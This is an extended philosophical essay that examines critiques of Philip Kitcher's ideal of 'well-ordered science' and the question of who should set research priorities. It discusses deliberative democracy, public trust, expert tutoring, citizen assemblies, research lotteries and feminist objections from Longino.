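Dewey, whom Kitcher claims as an inspiration, thought of democracy as people communicating and working together on shared problems. Matthew J. Brown, reviewing Kitcher's 2011 book, says Kitcher seems happy to let an elite make the decisions if its decisions come close to what the ideal conversation would conclude. Brown argues that Dewey would have preferred real engagement that approximated the ideal procedure, even if its results were much further from the ideal ones. He calls this a tension in Kitcher's position, not a contradiction. Mattarollo finds a similar tension, arguing that Kitcher's idea of democracy remains formal, although Kitcher turned to Dewey partly to get away from a formal idea of democracy.

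Real engagement matters partly because people change their aims when they run into obstacles. Richardson finds this idea in Dewey and objects that Kitcher tends to treat the ends of research, such as meeting everyone's basic needs, as given. Residents who help study their town's water supply might discover halfway through that they care more about who controls the water than about how clean it is. An outsider imagining their deliberations could easily miss this, because the residents didn't know it themselves when they started.

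Real engagement also connects decisions to the people who live under them. Fishkin and Mansbridge (2017) write that democratic legitimacy depends on "some real link" between the public will and public policy. An expert committee might reliably match the ideal agenda and still lack such a link.

Still, there must be a limit to how much worse the results of actual deliberation may be. If a lively deliberation in a rich country ignores a disease that kills children elsewhere, what the participants learned from one another does not make up for those deaths. The Deweyan view is most plausible when the people deliberating also suffer the consequences of their mistakes. In research they often don't, since the people affected may live abroad or not yet be born.

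Mini-publics don't fully solve the problem either. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that giving them a part in political decisions would make the political system as a whole less democratic, and she quotes Fishkin's own distinction between a sample speaking for the nation and "the entire citizenry actually speaking for itself". Only the few hundred people in the room actually deliberate, and everyone else has to accept their verdict on the hypothetical grounds that they would have agreed if they had been there.

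### What public trust requires

Kitcher's 2011 book is largely about restoring trust in science, and a hypothetical agreement seems a poor way to do that. In *Well-Ordered Science and Public Trust in Science*, Irzık and Kurtulmus set out what well-founded trust would involve. Their account concerns trust in what scientists tell the public, so it applies more directly to accepting scientific findings than to choosing research priorities.

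Irzık and Kurtulmus distinguish two levels of public trust in scientists. For basic trust, scientists must honestly report what they believe, on the basis of reliable research. The public must take the report as a reason to believe what it says, and must have good grounds for thinking that the scientists are honest and the research reliable. Enhanced trust also requires that, where public welfare is at stake, scientists weigh the risks of being wrong as the public would, and that the public has good reason to think they do. Irzık and Kurtulmus compare this with taking financial advice. A cautious investor might put some of her money into a venture recommended by a qualified adviser who enjoys risk, but all of it if the adviser were as cautious as she is.

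Kitcher's ideal of transparency requires everyone to be able to recognize and accept the methods scientists use to certify results, which he admits nobody could do for all of science. As a practical substitute, he proposes that a representative group of citizens hear the scientific consensus, the challenges to it and the scientists' replies, and keep asking questions until they have no doubts left. They would then report to everyone else. Irzık and Kurtulmus doubt that all the members of such a group could master the evidence on climate change in a few weeks, let alone pass it on. They think citizens can more easily judge the scientists by their qualifications, conflicts of interest and record of honesty. They also say that one-way tutoring "smacks of indoctrination", and want the experts to listen to citizens and sometimes learn from them.

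Shared values are harder to achieve. Irzık and Kurtulmus use the example of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, which a discredited 1998 paper linked to autism. Scientists have to consider how wrongly declaring the vaccine dangerous would affect the whole population. A parent thinking only of her own child has less to fear from that mistake if most other children have had the vaccine, and more to fear from scientists wrongly declaring it safe. She may therefore have only basic trust in the scientists and not vaccinate her child, although she would support vaccination if she were in charge of public health. If trust always required scientists and the public to agree about risks, as Kitcher's account implies, well-founded trust would be impossible here.

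Even when scientists share the public's values, the public needs a way to tell. Irzık and Kurtulmus suggest that people look at who the scientists are, since a profession drawn from every part of society is more likely to reflect everyone's values. They cite an experiment by Marcella Alsan and colleagues in which Black patients were more likely to follow medical advice from Black doctors, especially patients who distrusted the medical system. But diversity isn't enough if the new members have no influence. Black medical professionals took part in, but had little power over, the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated for decades.

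All of this counts against basing an agenda's authority on its match with what a hypothetical ideal deliberation would choose. If an agenda matched that choice exactly but nobody could tell, the public would have no better reason to trust the people who set it. But this point only partly supports the Deweyans, because people can have good reasons for trust without having taken part in any deliberation.

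### What can be said for hypothetical standards

Kitcher's main reply to his critics is that they confuse an aim with a way of reaching it. He made the distinction in his 2002 reply to Longino, and later added that reformers without some idea of where they want to go will be making "leaps in the dark". Kitcher (2013) also says that the value of an ideal lies in prompting plans to realize it better. This is a fair reply to the complaint that the deliberation is impractical, but it doesn't answer Keren, who asks why the result should be the aim. The economist Amartya Sen has also questioned whether reformers need an ideal, since people can tell that reducing discrimination makes a society more just without knowing what a perfectly just society would be.

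A better argument for hypothetical standards is that actual deliberation leaves people out. Future generations can't attend, and poor people elsewhere usually have no vote on the research budgets of rich countries. If only actual decisions counted, nobody could object on their behalf that a properly conducted vote had reached the wrong result. Kitcher's later work on ethics, described in Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, still centres on the ideal conversation. He thinks such a method could have brought about the abolition of slavery and wider opportunities for women sooner. That claim is hard to test, but an assembly of slaveholders was clearly not a sufficient judge of slavery. However, the ideal conversation also has an exclusion problem. In *The Experts, the Virtuous and the Wounded*, Lalumera (2025) points to a tension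 between including everyone and requiring participants to be virtuous.

Keren could accept most of this argument, because a hypothetical conversation can draw attention to the interests of people who were left out even if it has no authority of its own. But he and Kitcher disagree about whether anything makes an agenda right apart from such a conversation. For Kitcher, the only standard available is what people would agree to under the best conditions. Keren thinks this hypothetical agreement is evidence about a correct answer that no procedure determines. He doesn't say what does determine it, and concludes that people have to admit their moral uncertainty and try to reduce it.

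## Whether the ideal agenda can be known or approached

Even if the verdict of imagined ideal deliberators had authority, someone would still have to find out what it was, and Larroulet Philippi argues that nobody can. Kitcher's main reply to his critics is that they confuse an aim with a way of reaching it. That reply doesn't meet this objection, since people can adopt an aim before they know how to reach it but still have to know what the aim is. If nobody knows which agenda the ideal deliberators would choose, nobody can tell how far the present agenda is from it.

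### Ideal-answers and ideal-procedures

Larroulet Philippi distinguishes ideal-answers, which are results, from ideal-procedures, which are ways of deciding. His example of an ideal-answer is the set of principles that John Rawls proposed for a just society. Rawls derived them from the original position, but people can defend them on other grounds and apply them without going through the original position again. Democracy is an ideal-procedure for settling who should govern. A theorist can describe fair elections in detail without knowing who would win, so settling who should govern requires holding an election as close to the ideal as possible and accepting the result.

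He classes Kitcher's standard for the research agenda as an ideal-answer, because Kitcher wants institutions to match the deliberators' choices by whatever means. Some passages in Kitcher's 2011 book recommend imitating the deliberation, but on simpler matters, such as rules for animal experiments. For the agenda, Kitcher insists in the book that "any actual conversation of this type is impossible". Kitcher also announces one of the deliberators' conclusions, the fair-share principle, which he could hardly do if people had to hold the discussion to learn its result.

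The classification seems right, but it raises a problem for Kitcher's practical advice. In 2001 Kitcher suggested that "enlightened democracy", in which a tutored group representing the widespread points of view sets the agenda, might do better than leaving the choice to scientists and their funders. He admitted that he lacked the sociological information to show this. More sociology might not be enough, since a researcher comparing the two arrangements would need to know the ideal agenda to see which came closer to it.

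### What Rawls simplified

Rawls also had to work out what imaginary people would choose, and he simplified the problem as much as he could. His deliberators stand behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides from them who they are and what they in particular want. They are self-interested, all want the same general-purpose goods, such as income and liberties, and choose from a short list of principles. This turns the question into one for decision theory, about what a rational person would choose under uncertainty. Philosophers still disagree about the answer. Larroulet Philippi cites a 2018 paper by Johan Gustafsson, who argues that people behind the veil would not choose the difference principle, Rawls's rule that inequalities must bring the greatest benefit to the worst off.

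Kitcher's deliberators get none of this help. They represent everyone, including the unborn, and their wishes differ and change. They also have no short list to choose from, so they have to produce the whole agenda, with an amount for every project. The 2011 book often discusses single decisions, such as whether to fund the Human Genome Project, which makes their task look more predictable than it is. Dividing a budget among just ten fields, in steps of 10 percent, allows 92,378 different agendas.

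A large number of options wouldn't matter if a formula picked out the best one. One might look for such a formula by predicting the deliberators' principles and deriving the projects from them. Larroulet Philippi finds this more plausible within a single area such as medicine, where one can at least measure every disease by the suffering it causes, but he denies that even there the ideal determines which principle the deliberators would adopt. There is no such measure for comparing different areas. A malaria vaccine, a study of how children learn to read and a map of distant galaxies have no obvious unit in common. The physicist Alvin Weinberg wrote in *Criteria for Scientific Choice* (1963) that whoever sets priorities for all of science has to place "incommensurable" fields "on the same scale of values".

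A utilitarian could propose well-being as the unit, but Kitcher has given up that option. His scale has to come from the deliberators' revised preferences, which are what an outsider is trying to predict.

### Why a mini-public can't supply the answer

If nobody can work out the ideal deliberators' verdict by reasoning, perhaps a small group could predict it by deliberating. Larroulet Philippi replies that such a prediction is only as good as the group's resemblance to the ideal one. The ideal deliberators are fully tutored and mutually engaged, and they represent every interest that the agenda affects. Following the political theorist Robert Goodin, he counts an interest as affected whenever the decision might affect it, which includes the interests of everyone, everywhere, now and in the future. A few dozen well-briefed citizens would resemble the ideal group only slightly.

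Forecasts of the ideal verdict would also be impossible to correct, because nobody ever observes that verdict. A meteorologist can improve a crude model by comparing its predictions with the weather, but the organizers of a mini-public, or anyone who simulated the deliberators on a computer, would never learn how far their result was from the ideal.

These arguments make a convincing case that people cannot know the complete ideal agenda, but Kitcher never expected them to. He called it an "impossible dream" to review every possible institution and calculate which was best, and said that people want "a feasible approximation". His position could still hold if people can tell which of two agendas is closer to the ideal without knowing the ideal in full.

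### Whether reformers need a picture of perfection

Kitcher defends ideal theory, the approach in political philosophy of describing a perfect end-state and judging the real world by it, when he warns about "leaps in the dark". He adds that an ideal is meaningful only if people can imagine a path that might lead towards it. Larroulet Philippi's objection makes it hard to see how the ideal agenda could meet this condition.

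Sen (2008), in *The Idea of Justice*, argues that a picture of perfection is neither necessary nor sufficient for judging improvements. It isn't necessary because people can compare two things directly. They can compare the heights of Kilimanjaro and Mount McKinley without knowing that Everest is the highest mountain. Likewise, they can compare the United States when more than 40 million people lacked medical insurance with the same country after it had fixed only that problem. The second would clearly be less unjust, though still not perfectly just.

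Knowing the ideal agenda isn't sufficient for comparing other agendas either, because it doesn't provide a way to measure their distance from the ideal. Suppose the ideal agenda gave 50 percent of the budget to medicine, 30 percent to agriculture and 20 percent to astronomy. One government moves 10 percent of the budget from astronomy to medicine, and another moves the same share from agriculture to astronomy. Both have departed from the ideal by the same share of the budget. The second change is probably much worse if it leaves a crop disease uncontrolled, but the ideal percentages don't show this.

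Sen accepts that direct comparisons may leave some pairs unranked, and that a series of improvements may never lead to a single best arrangement. Legislators could accept these limits, since they usually choose between this year's budget and a few alternatives. But Sen's mountain example is too easy, because everyone agrees to compare mountains by height. Weinberg's problem is that research fields have no equivalent measure.

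Valentini (2010), in *A Paradigm Shift in Theorizing about Justice*, raises a related objection. She agrees that people can recognize arbitrary arrests as unjust without a theory, but thinks this matters little because they need a theory for cases where they disagree. It is much less clear whether a society that arbitrarily arrests some citizens is worse than one that leaves some of them destitute. Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) mentions another hard case, in which one generation must make sacrifices so that later ones can live in a more just society. Funding basic research can involve a mild version of this choice.

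Valentini also points out that Rawls's theory does support comparisons. Rawls ranks his principles, so anyone who accepts them can conclude that violating basic liberties is worse than any inequality of income. This is a good defence of Rawls, but it doesn't work for Kitcher, because his ideal consists of projects and amounts of money rather than ranked principles. Even a complete list of those projects and amounts wouldn't show which departures from it were the most serious.

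### Finding faults without the whole agenda

Kitcher describes how the deliberators think and uses this description to look for faults in how real institutions set priorities. In one example, he asks readers to suppose that, before anyone developed the contraceptive pill, men would have preferred a pill for women and women a pill for men, and that researchers followed the men's preference. Work on the female pill would then have made further work on it cheaper and more likely to succeed. A male pill developed later would cost more or have worse side effects, so women might keep choosing the female pill even though they would have preferred a male one of equal quality. Kitcher calls this a "Nonrepresentational Ratchet", because neglecting a group once can lead to further neglect. He doesn't claim that this happened, but historians could investigate whether it did without knowing what share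 of all research money contraception deserves.

Another example is Kitcher's response to supporters of the Human Genome Project, who argued in part that genetic testing could prevent the births of children with devastating diseases. He observed that about a million American children were living in apartments with toxic levels of lead, and that anyone concerned about the quality of children's lives should also want to remove the lead. This is a strong argument, and it relies only on a fact about housing and a principle that the project's supporters already accepted. Because it doesn't require an ideal deliberation, it fits Sen's view better than Kitcher's.

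The imagined deliberation is more useful when correcting people's ignorance and correcting their indifference would shift priorities in the same direction. Suppose legislators cut research on an infection because they don't realize that a treatment is within reach, and because the sufferers live abroad. Better information and concern for the sufferers would each make them favour the research. We can then be fairly confident that ideal deliberators would spend more on it, but we can't tell how much more. The corrections can also conflict. Learning that a disease is almost untreatable would lower its priority, while listening to the patients might raise it. To predict the result, we would need to know how much weight ideal deliberators would give each consideration, and nobody knows this.

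Kitcher himself is cautious about such judgements, warning that scientists who fail to get money for a favourite project can't simply blame public ignorance, since well-informed citizens might have refused too. Partial comparisons therefore save some of the ideal's practical value, mostly where the present agenda is badly wrong, but they can't show that an institution is bringing the agenda as a whole closer to the right one.

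### Two attempts to use the ideal

Reydon (2020), in *How can science be well-ordered in times of crisis*, applies the ideal to research during the COVID-19 pandemic. Funding agencies had moved money from fields such as cancer research to the new virus, while governments and companies ran separate vaccine programmes. Apart perhaps from the efforts of the World Health Organization, there was no global debate about priorities. Reydon proposes that individual scientists, officials and interest groups use the ideal as a "beacon", by asking what an ideal deliberation would or could have decided and setting their priorities accordingly. He thinks this could include more people's interests than a national debate, because participants in a national debate speak mainly for their own society.

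Reydon uses the ideal to take a broader view of the problem. The pandemic was a medical problem for someone who was infected, an economic one for someone who lost a job, and an educational one for parents whose children's schools had closed. He concludes that researchers should also study the effects of lockdowns on different social groups, the legitimacy of restricting people's rights, and online teaching. He had to identify these needs himself, and he doesn't rank them. A funder who accepted his whole argument would still not know how much money to move from vaccines to research on homeschooling. Asking what the deliberators *could* have decided makes the test easier to apply, but many incompatible agendas would pass it. Reydon concedes that his proposal won't produce an allocation that meets everyone's needs.

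In *The Conflict over Białowieża Forest in the Light of Philip Kitcher's Ideal*, Kula, Wróblewski and Starościc (2023) used the ideal to design an actual debate. Białowieża, on the border between Poland and Belarus, is among Europe's best-preserved lowland forests. In 2016 Poland's environment minister approved a threefold increase in logging in one district to control an outbreak of spruce bark beetles. Foresters wanted to remove infested trees to protect the rest. Many biologists wanted to let natural processes deal with the beetles, and argued that other species depend on the dead wood. Each side had its own experts. The European Union's Court of Justice ordered a halt to the logging in July 2017 and ruled it illegal in April 2018. In Kula and colleagues' view, this halted the conflict without resolving it.

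The proposal takes full representation, tutoring and mutual engagement from Kitcher. He gives no specific guidance on design, so the proposal adds the rest. A university would host the debate, and philosophers would moderate it. A panel of experts from forestry, biology, economics, law and other fields would meet first and provide the basis for the briefing materials. A second, broader group would then deliberate. The two levels are meant to answer accusations of bias in the briefings, but the philosophers would write the materials for both, so participants would have to trust the philosophers instead.

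Kula and colleagues also make agreement harder to reach than Kitcher does, because their deliberators continue until every participant is satisfied, whereas his vote if they can't reach a consensus. A side that benefits from delay could refuse to be satisfied. The proposal was not put into practice, and it concerns how to manage a forest more than what to research, so it is weak evidence about whether anyone could approach an ideal agenda. Kula and colleagues warn that politicians might ignore the outcome, that the public might not trust the scientists, and that the long dispute has made people less willing to compromise.

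They don't say whether ideal deliberators would have cut down the trees. In Larroulet Philippi's terms, they have turned Kitcher's ideal-answer into an ideal-procedure. This avoids his objection, because people can deliberate without knowing the result in advance. If Kitcher made the same change for the research agenda, though, he could no longer condemn an agenda for differing from the one ideal deliberators would choose. He could only criticize how people arrived at it.

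## Tutoring and the competence of lay citizens

Any real deliberation about research priorities needs participants who know enough to choose well. Kitcher relies on scientists to tutor them, and the plan for a debate over Białowieża Forest relied on expert briefings. Some critics doubt that a briefing could teach people enough. Others think it could, but worry about who would do the teaching.

### What a briefing can't teach

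Research on a terrible disease can still be a poor use of money this year. Judging that requires knowing whether the existing methods are good enough yet. It also helps to know, for example, that chemists in another department are about to finish a tool that will halve the cost of the work. Researchers learn much of this from years of failed experiments and conversations with colleagues, and they can't always put it into words.

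Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge and thought science depended on it. He praised scientists for ignoring, rather than trying to refute, an article in *Nature* which claimed that the gestation periods of some mammals were multiples of pi. An outsider who asked why might not have got a satisfying answer, and a weekend of talks wouldn't have taught her to make such judgements herself.

Kitcher's answer is to divide the labour in his procedure, so that scientists estimate the chances of each result and citizens say how much they want it. In a passage that Eigi quotes, Kitcher writes that individuals have "a better understanding of aspects of their own predicament than do outsiders". In 2024 the psychologist Goda Perlaviciute made a similar argument about climate assemblies. According to Environmental Psychology Groningen's *Values rise to the top in Dutch national climate citizens assembly*,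 she said citizens should count as experts on their own values and so don't need to be scientific specialists.

This is a good answer to Polanyi where research has a practical aim. A patient can choose between two operations without being able to perform either, provided the surgeon gives her honest odds. The answer is weaker for basic research, where a layperson may need to learn much physics before she can understand why anyone would want the result.

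### Facts that carry values

The division of labour also depends on experts being able to report facts and chances without bringing in their own values. Kurtulmuş, in *The Democratization of Science*, gives an example of how this can go wrong. Suppose the public wants to close a factory if its emissions harm people's health, and asks scientists whether they do. If the scientists demand very strong evidence before calling a chemical harmful, the factory will probably stay open, and their caution will have effectively decided the matter even though the public set the goal.

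Scientists could try to avoid this by giving only probabilities and leaving the public to decide how much risk to accept. This would help, but estimating a probability also involves choices. If deliberators ask how likely a project is to produce a successful cancer therapy, someone has to decide whether a drug that adds two months of life is a success. Two experts who agree about every experiment so far may put the chance at 0.1 and 0.3 because they define success differently. Deliberators could choose the definition themselves, but only if someone told them that the estimate depended on it.

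Tutors also decide which projects to describe. Kurtulmuş points out that scientists can concentrate on preventing cancer or treating it, and can look for its causes in people's habits or their surroundings. These choices affect which policies the public can later consider. A citizen whose tutors describe five possible treatments and no way of preventing the disease will probably choose a treatment.

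Eigi finds a related problem in tutored preferences, since what research can achieve now depends partly on whose wishes earlier researchers ignored. In Kitcher's example of the contraceptive pill, an honest tutor would have to say that a male pill now has poor prospects. Women who wanted a male pill might then settle for something else, and the deliberators would count this as an informed preference.

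Even the description of a problem can favour one solution. Kitcher thinks well-ordered science would support genetically modified crops as a potentially valuable tool for regions where present farming fails. Eigi contrasts this with the philosopher Hugh Lacey's argument that biotechnologists treat a seed as a biological object to be improved by raising its yield. For some farming communities, a seed is also part of a yearly cycle of saving and replanting, and of a way of life that large commercial farms tend to displace. A farmer from such a community might object to how scientists had posed the problem, but under Kitcher's procedure she is asked only about her needs and not for criticism of the experts' concepts.

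Kitcher could reply that she is free to name independence from seed companies as one of her needs, and that mutually engaged deliberators would take it seriously. That would put the need on the list of goals. But the experts would still decide which projects could meet it, and they might know little about the alternatives to their own approach.

### Who does the tutoring

Kitcher's tutors have a conflict of interest. Scientists take part in the ideal deliberation as people whose own curiosity deserves weight, but they also brief everyone else on which questions are promising. Kitcher stipulates that the experts have no personal stake in the research they assess, yet he also believes that scientists tend to overrate their own fields. Eigi notes that Kitcher had previously explained how ambitious, stubborn scientists could still advance knowledge as a community, as when chemists chasing a prize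 divide themselves among rival methods. He offers no similar explanation of how biased tutors could together give an impartial briefing.

One practical remedy is to show people where the experts disagree. RIFS (2025) describes a Polish citizens' assembly on food, whose second weekend began with the results of a structured consultation among experts. The presenters covered both the points on which most of the experts agreed and those on which they differed. Some members were surprised that the experts disagreed. The organizers explained that the answers could depend on an expert's background, and that questions without a consensus were ideal for citizens to discuss. The members' surprise suggests that a single lecturer could easily have presented one side of a dispute as settled science. However, this remedy only works for disagreements that the organizers know about, and it can't reveal an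 assumption that all the experts share. If an AI system gave the briefing, whoever chose its sources and instructions would face the same problem.

Citizens can sometimes correct their tutors. Kurtulmuş mentions residents of Woburn, Massachusetts, who discovered a cluster of leukaemia cases in their town and traced its cause. AIDS patients and activists improved research on the disease, and parents of children with spinal muscular atrophy collected clinical data and set up a research institute. Laypeople may also know whether a solution will work outside the laboratory. Farm workers who use a pesticide every day can tell scientists whether anyone could follow the safety instructions in a field. Kitcher welcomes some contributions from laypeople, such as amateur astronomers' observations, but Eigi objects that he gives laypeople's factual knowledge no role in choosing the research agenda.

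These cases show that laypeople can master technical material, but not that a random sample of citizens would, and Kurtulmuş calls them exceptional. The people involved had a powerful reason to learn, and many of them spent far longer on it than a mini-public could. Technical skill also doesn't guarantee good judgement. *Anarchy and Covid-19* cites a study of the Covid-sceptic movement, whose members published numerous tutorials on how to obtain and analyse government health data. Like the Woburn residents, they checked the experts' work for themselves, but many of them came to reject well-supported conclusions.

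### Feyerabend's jury and Shaw's lottery

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend wanted laypeople to do more than state their wishes. He set out part of his case in a short manuscript, probably from the early 1990s, which Shaw, Elliott and Oliveira published with a commentary in *On Feyerabend’s “On the Responsibility of Scientists”*. He argued that experts rarely agree on difficult questions and that their opinions tend to gather around two or three positions with political allies, so someone has to choose between them. In a jury trial, experts testify and are cross-examined, but laypeople decide whom to believe.

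He also thought scientists were poor judges of what deserved study, because they follow success. After the discovery of the structure of DNA, he wrote, every young biologist tried to get into molecular biology, which offered excitement, prizes and well-paid posts. They neglected other parts of biology, where there was also truth to find. Kitcher had feared that uninformed citizens would pour money into a few "hot topics". If Feyerabend is right, leaving the choice to scientists won't prevent this.

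Feyerabend's jury has one clear advantage over Kitcher's tutoring in that it doesn't need impartial experts. A lawyer who wants to win has good reason to expose weaknesses in the other side's testimony. But a trial usually has two sides and a narrow question, whereas a research budget has thousands of claimants and few people with the time or motive to cross-examine them. The jury would suit a dispute over one large project, such as a particle collider, better than the division of a whole budget.

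Feyerabend's argument from the experts' faults gives laypeople a good claim to question scientists and be heard, but not to overrule them, as he also wanted. To justify that, he appealed to a right. In *Science in a Free Society* (1978) he held that taxpayers should have a say in any institution they pay for, and that laypeople should have "the upper hand" on the committees that decide. He accepted that science might get worse as a result, which people who don't already believe in such a right will see as a serious drawback. Citizens could also use their power to shut out the unpopular lines of research that Feyerabend most wanted to protect. Selinger (2003), in *Feyerabend's democratic critique of expertise*, observed that commentators had questioned his picture of experts but had not checked his picture of laypeople.

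Shaw (2018), in *Feyerabend's well-ordered science*, draws another argument from Feyerabend, which is a problem for both Kitcher's tutors and Feyerabend's jurors. Both need to know which research is likely to achieve which goal. Shaw calls the assumption that people can predict this reasonably well the "projection postulate", and thinks it holds much less often than Kitcher needs. For example, in 1910, work on the radiation of hot bodies counted as research on quantum mechanics. It later also proved relevant to understanding the greenhouse effect, but nobody choosing projects for their bearing on climate change could have known that at the time. Shaw allows that forecasts may be good enough for urgent problems and for the next steps in an established programme.

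If he is right, the expertise objection is weaker, because scientists lack much of the foresight that supposedly sets them apart from citizens. Peer review offers some support for his view. According to a note in *Feyerabend's well-ordered science*, the reliability of reviewers' ratings reached only 0.47 even after researchers corrected for known biases, when the usual standard is between 0.8 and 0.9. Reviewers who disagree that much can't all be detecting the same promise in a proposal, though they may still be able to tell a good proposal from a hopeless one.

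Shaw's proposal relies on that weaker ability. Reviewers would reject the work of cranks, and a lottery would choose among the rest with equal chances. Established programmes could still get long-term grants. A lottery might also save effort. Shaw cites an estimate that applicants to Australia's medical research council spent 550 working years on their proposals for a single round in 2012. In his later essay *The high priests of science are holding it hostage*, he argues for spreading money more widely and trusting scientists to be "wild, diverse and unpredictable". So although he starts from Feyerabend, he doesn't propose giving lay citizens control.

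A lottery can't replace the choice of priorities. Suppose a funder can pay for 100 of 1,000 acceptable proposals, of which 900 concern cancer and 10 concern malaria. On average, 90 of the grants will go to cancer and one to malaria. The lottery is fair to the applicants but preserves any imbalance among their proposals. To change the result, someone would have to set aside money for malaria before the draw, and deciding how much requires a judgement about needs. Citizens are better placed to make that judgement than to rank the proposals.

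### Trials with real citizens

A Dutch project called Climate Research in Dialogue tried to give citizens a say in setting priorities for climate research. Van der Stoep, Harambam and Willems (2025), in *Democratising science?*, describe the nine meetings their team held in four regions between November 2023 and May 2024. The team wanted participants to agree on priorities that could inform the Dutch research agenda.

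The organizers had planned to select participants by lot, balancing the sample by demographic group and by how close people felt to science. They had no access to public records, so recruiters approached people in the street and offered 50 euros per event. When too few people signed up, the team advertised through local organizations, posters and social media, and accepted everyone who registered. The participants still varied considerably in age, gender and education, but some had signed up on their own initiative, and people interested in climate change were probably more likely to do so.

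Each region held two days of discussion. Citizens began in small, self-run groups, using the organizers' prompts to work out which themes mattered most to them. Climate researchers and policymakers joined only on the second day, as group members, not lecturers. This reverses Kitcher's order, in which tutoring comes before people settle their preferences. It gave the professionals less control over the options and made the discussion more equal. But citizens set their first priorities without hearing what research could deliver, so the event tested their ability to say what they cared about more than their ability to use a briefing.

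The 114 citizens and 41 professionals who took part produced a set of priorities under six main themes. The people responsible for the research agenda had wanted new questions, but they concluded that past and current research already broadly covered these priorities. They took this as confirmation that their work was adequate, and made less use of the priorities than the organizers had hoped.

That response could mean that citizens and scientists largely agree, but a list of themes can't show whether citizens would have divided the money differently. A funder that spends 1 percent of its budget on flood protection and one that spends 40 percent can both say they cover it. The organizers concluded that a future dialogue should get a formal commitment from funders before it starts.

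The Dutch dialogue was also shorter than an ordinary citizens' assembly. DemNext's *Impact Report 2025* describes assemblies of roughly 20 to 200 people, chosen by lot, who typically meet for at least five or six days over several months and ideally have a mandate from a public authority. The Dutch participants had two days, plus an optional national event, and no such mandate. Their limited influence is therefore weak evidence about what citizens could achieve in a better-supported process.

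The European Commission came closer to the usual design in 2025, when it convened a panel on the European Union's next long-term budget. Adam Mickiewicz University's *Observation of the European Citizens’ Panel on a New EU Budget* (2025) reports that 150 randomly selected citizens from all 27 member states met between March and May. *23 recommendations on the EU budget* explains that they had to consider which priorities the EU should spend its limited money on. Research was only a small part of this, since the budget also covers areas such as defence, migration and regional development. The European Commission's *Citizens help shape the EU’s long-term budget* says the panel "profoundly shaped" the proposal that followed in July. The Commission had an interest in saying so, and a resemblance between the recommendations and the proposal doesn't show that the panel changed anyone's mind.

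Some exercises give citizens a much narrower task. In 2014 NASA held citizen forums on its planned asteroid mission, where participants compared two designs, one for capturing a small asteroid whole and one for taking a boulder from a larger one. Such a forum can show whether laypeople are able to weigh a technical trade-off, but not whether they would have chosen an asteroid mission over a space telescope, or over spending the money on something other than space, because NASA had already settled those questions.

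### Measuring competence

J-PAL's *Science by Consensus* compares lay and expert opinion on the total research budget. In surveys of 115 experts and 2,008 Americans, about 83 percent of the experts and 81 percent of the citizens supported more spending on research and development. The experts underestimated the citizens' support. This counts against the fear that citizens without tutoring would underfund science. But the two groups could agree about the total and still want to spend it on entirely different things, and the expertise objection applies to that choice.

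Henry Sauermann, who studies citizens' part in funding decisions, thinks experts and citizens have complementary strengths. In a press release from idw, he and his co-authors suggest that experts bring technical knowledge and rigour, while citizens "may better reflect societal needs and priorities". This matches Kitcher's division of labour, though they present it as a possibility.

Deliberative polls come closer to testing what tutoring does, because organizers can ask a random sample the same questions before and after the briefing and discussion. In his 2011 book, Kitcher proposes using such polls for science. He describes James Fishkin's question as "How?" and his own as "Where?", meaning that Fishkin works out how to run a good deliberation and Kitcher works out which decisions about science need one. By Fishkin's account, the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable electricity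 rose during the Texas polls from an average of about half to more than four in five.

A poll can also include factual questions, and better scores after tutoring are good evidence that people have learned something. Changes in opinion are harder to interpret, since people may have picked up their tutors' priorities along with the facts. Organizers of a poll on research priorities could check for this by randomly assigning half the participants to be briefed by, say, molecular biologists and the other half by public health researchers. If both halves learned equally well but ended up with different priorities, the choice of tutors would have made the difference. If they reached similar priorities, critics would have less reason to worry about who did the tutoring, though both groups of tutors could still have left out the same options.

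## Feminist and socially responsible science criticisms

Well-briefed citizens could still agree on an unjust research agenda. Feminist philosophers of science, who study how ideas about sex and gender shape research, have given reasons to think a fair procedure for choosing questions isn't enough. Helen Longino holds that values need open criticism throughout research, not only when people choose the questions. Janet Kourany holds that research should promote equality whether or not citizens would choose that goal after deliberating.

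### Longino and the values inside research

Longino reviewed Kitcher's 2001 book sympathetically but remarked that some readers would think he had not moved far enough from his earlier views about knowledge. Her own work gives a reason to object to his leaving methods to scientists. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), she argued that data support a hypothesis only given background assumptions, and that social values can enter through those assumptions. One of her examples is the chipped stones found near early human remains. Researchers who assumed that men's hunting drove human evolution interpreted the stones as tools for killing and butchering animals, while those who gave women's gathering the central role interpreted them as tools for digging up and preparing plants. A public vote to fund research on early tools would not have influenced which assumption the researchers made.

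Longino's remedy is criticism from people who don't share the assumptions. In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002) she set conditions for a community's criticism to work. One is "tempered equality" of intellectual authority, which means people earn a hearing by the quality of their arguments, not by their wealth or position. If a community ignores objections from women or junior researchers, its consensus may reflect only who has power in it.

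Kitcher stipulates that his ideal deliberators are mutually engaged, and he expects citizens to be both well informed and unselfish. Eigi, who uses Longino's ideas to build an alternative account, points out that Kitcher is much more realistic about scientists, whose faults he expects a community to put to use. In 2011 he also welcomed the new approaches women had brought to primatology, without asking whether they expressed anything essentially female. Eigi argues that expecting so much of citizens makes real participation look both hopeless, because nobody is that good, and unnecessary, because someone else can work out what better people would say.

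In *Reply to Helen Longino*, Kitcher (2002) answered with his distinction between an aim and a way of reaching it, and invited social scientists to help find the way. Longino had also asked how privately funded research could come under the ideal. He found the question "somewhat peculiar", because anyone who accepts the ideal should resist privatization, which lets the untutored preferences of the rich and powerful influence research. His reply addresses unequal power over money, but Longino's condition also covers unequal power within a discussion, which could persist even if the public paid for all research.

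Kitcher thought his most important disagreement with Longino was about pluralism, the view that science needs many different ways of representing nature. Longino's version allows several accounts of the same thing to be adequate by their own standards yet inconsistent with one another. Kitcher agrees that the theories scientists accept at any time will probably conflict somewhere. For example, Niels Bohr's model of the atom, in which electrons jump between shells, was inconsistent with classical electromagnetism. But scientists took that conflict as a reason to do more research, and Kitcher holds that all the representations that really fit nature are consistent with one another. An ant colony can be like an organism in some respects and like a group of organisms in others without contradiction. He challenged Longino to produce a clear case that his version of pluralism couldn't handle.

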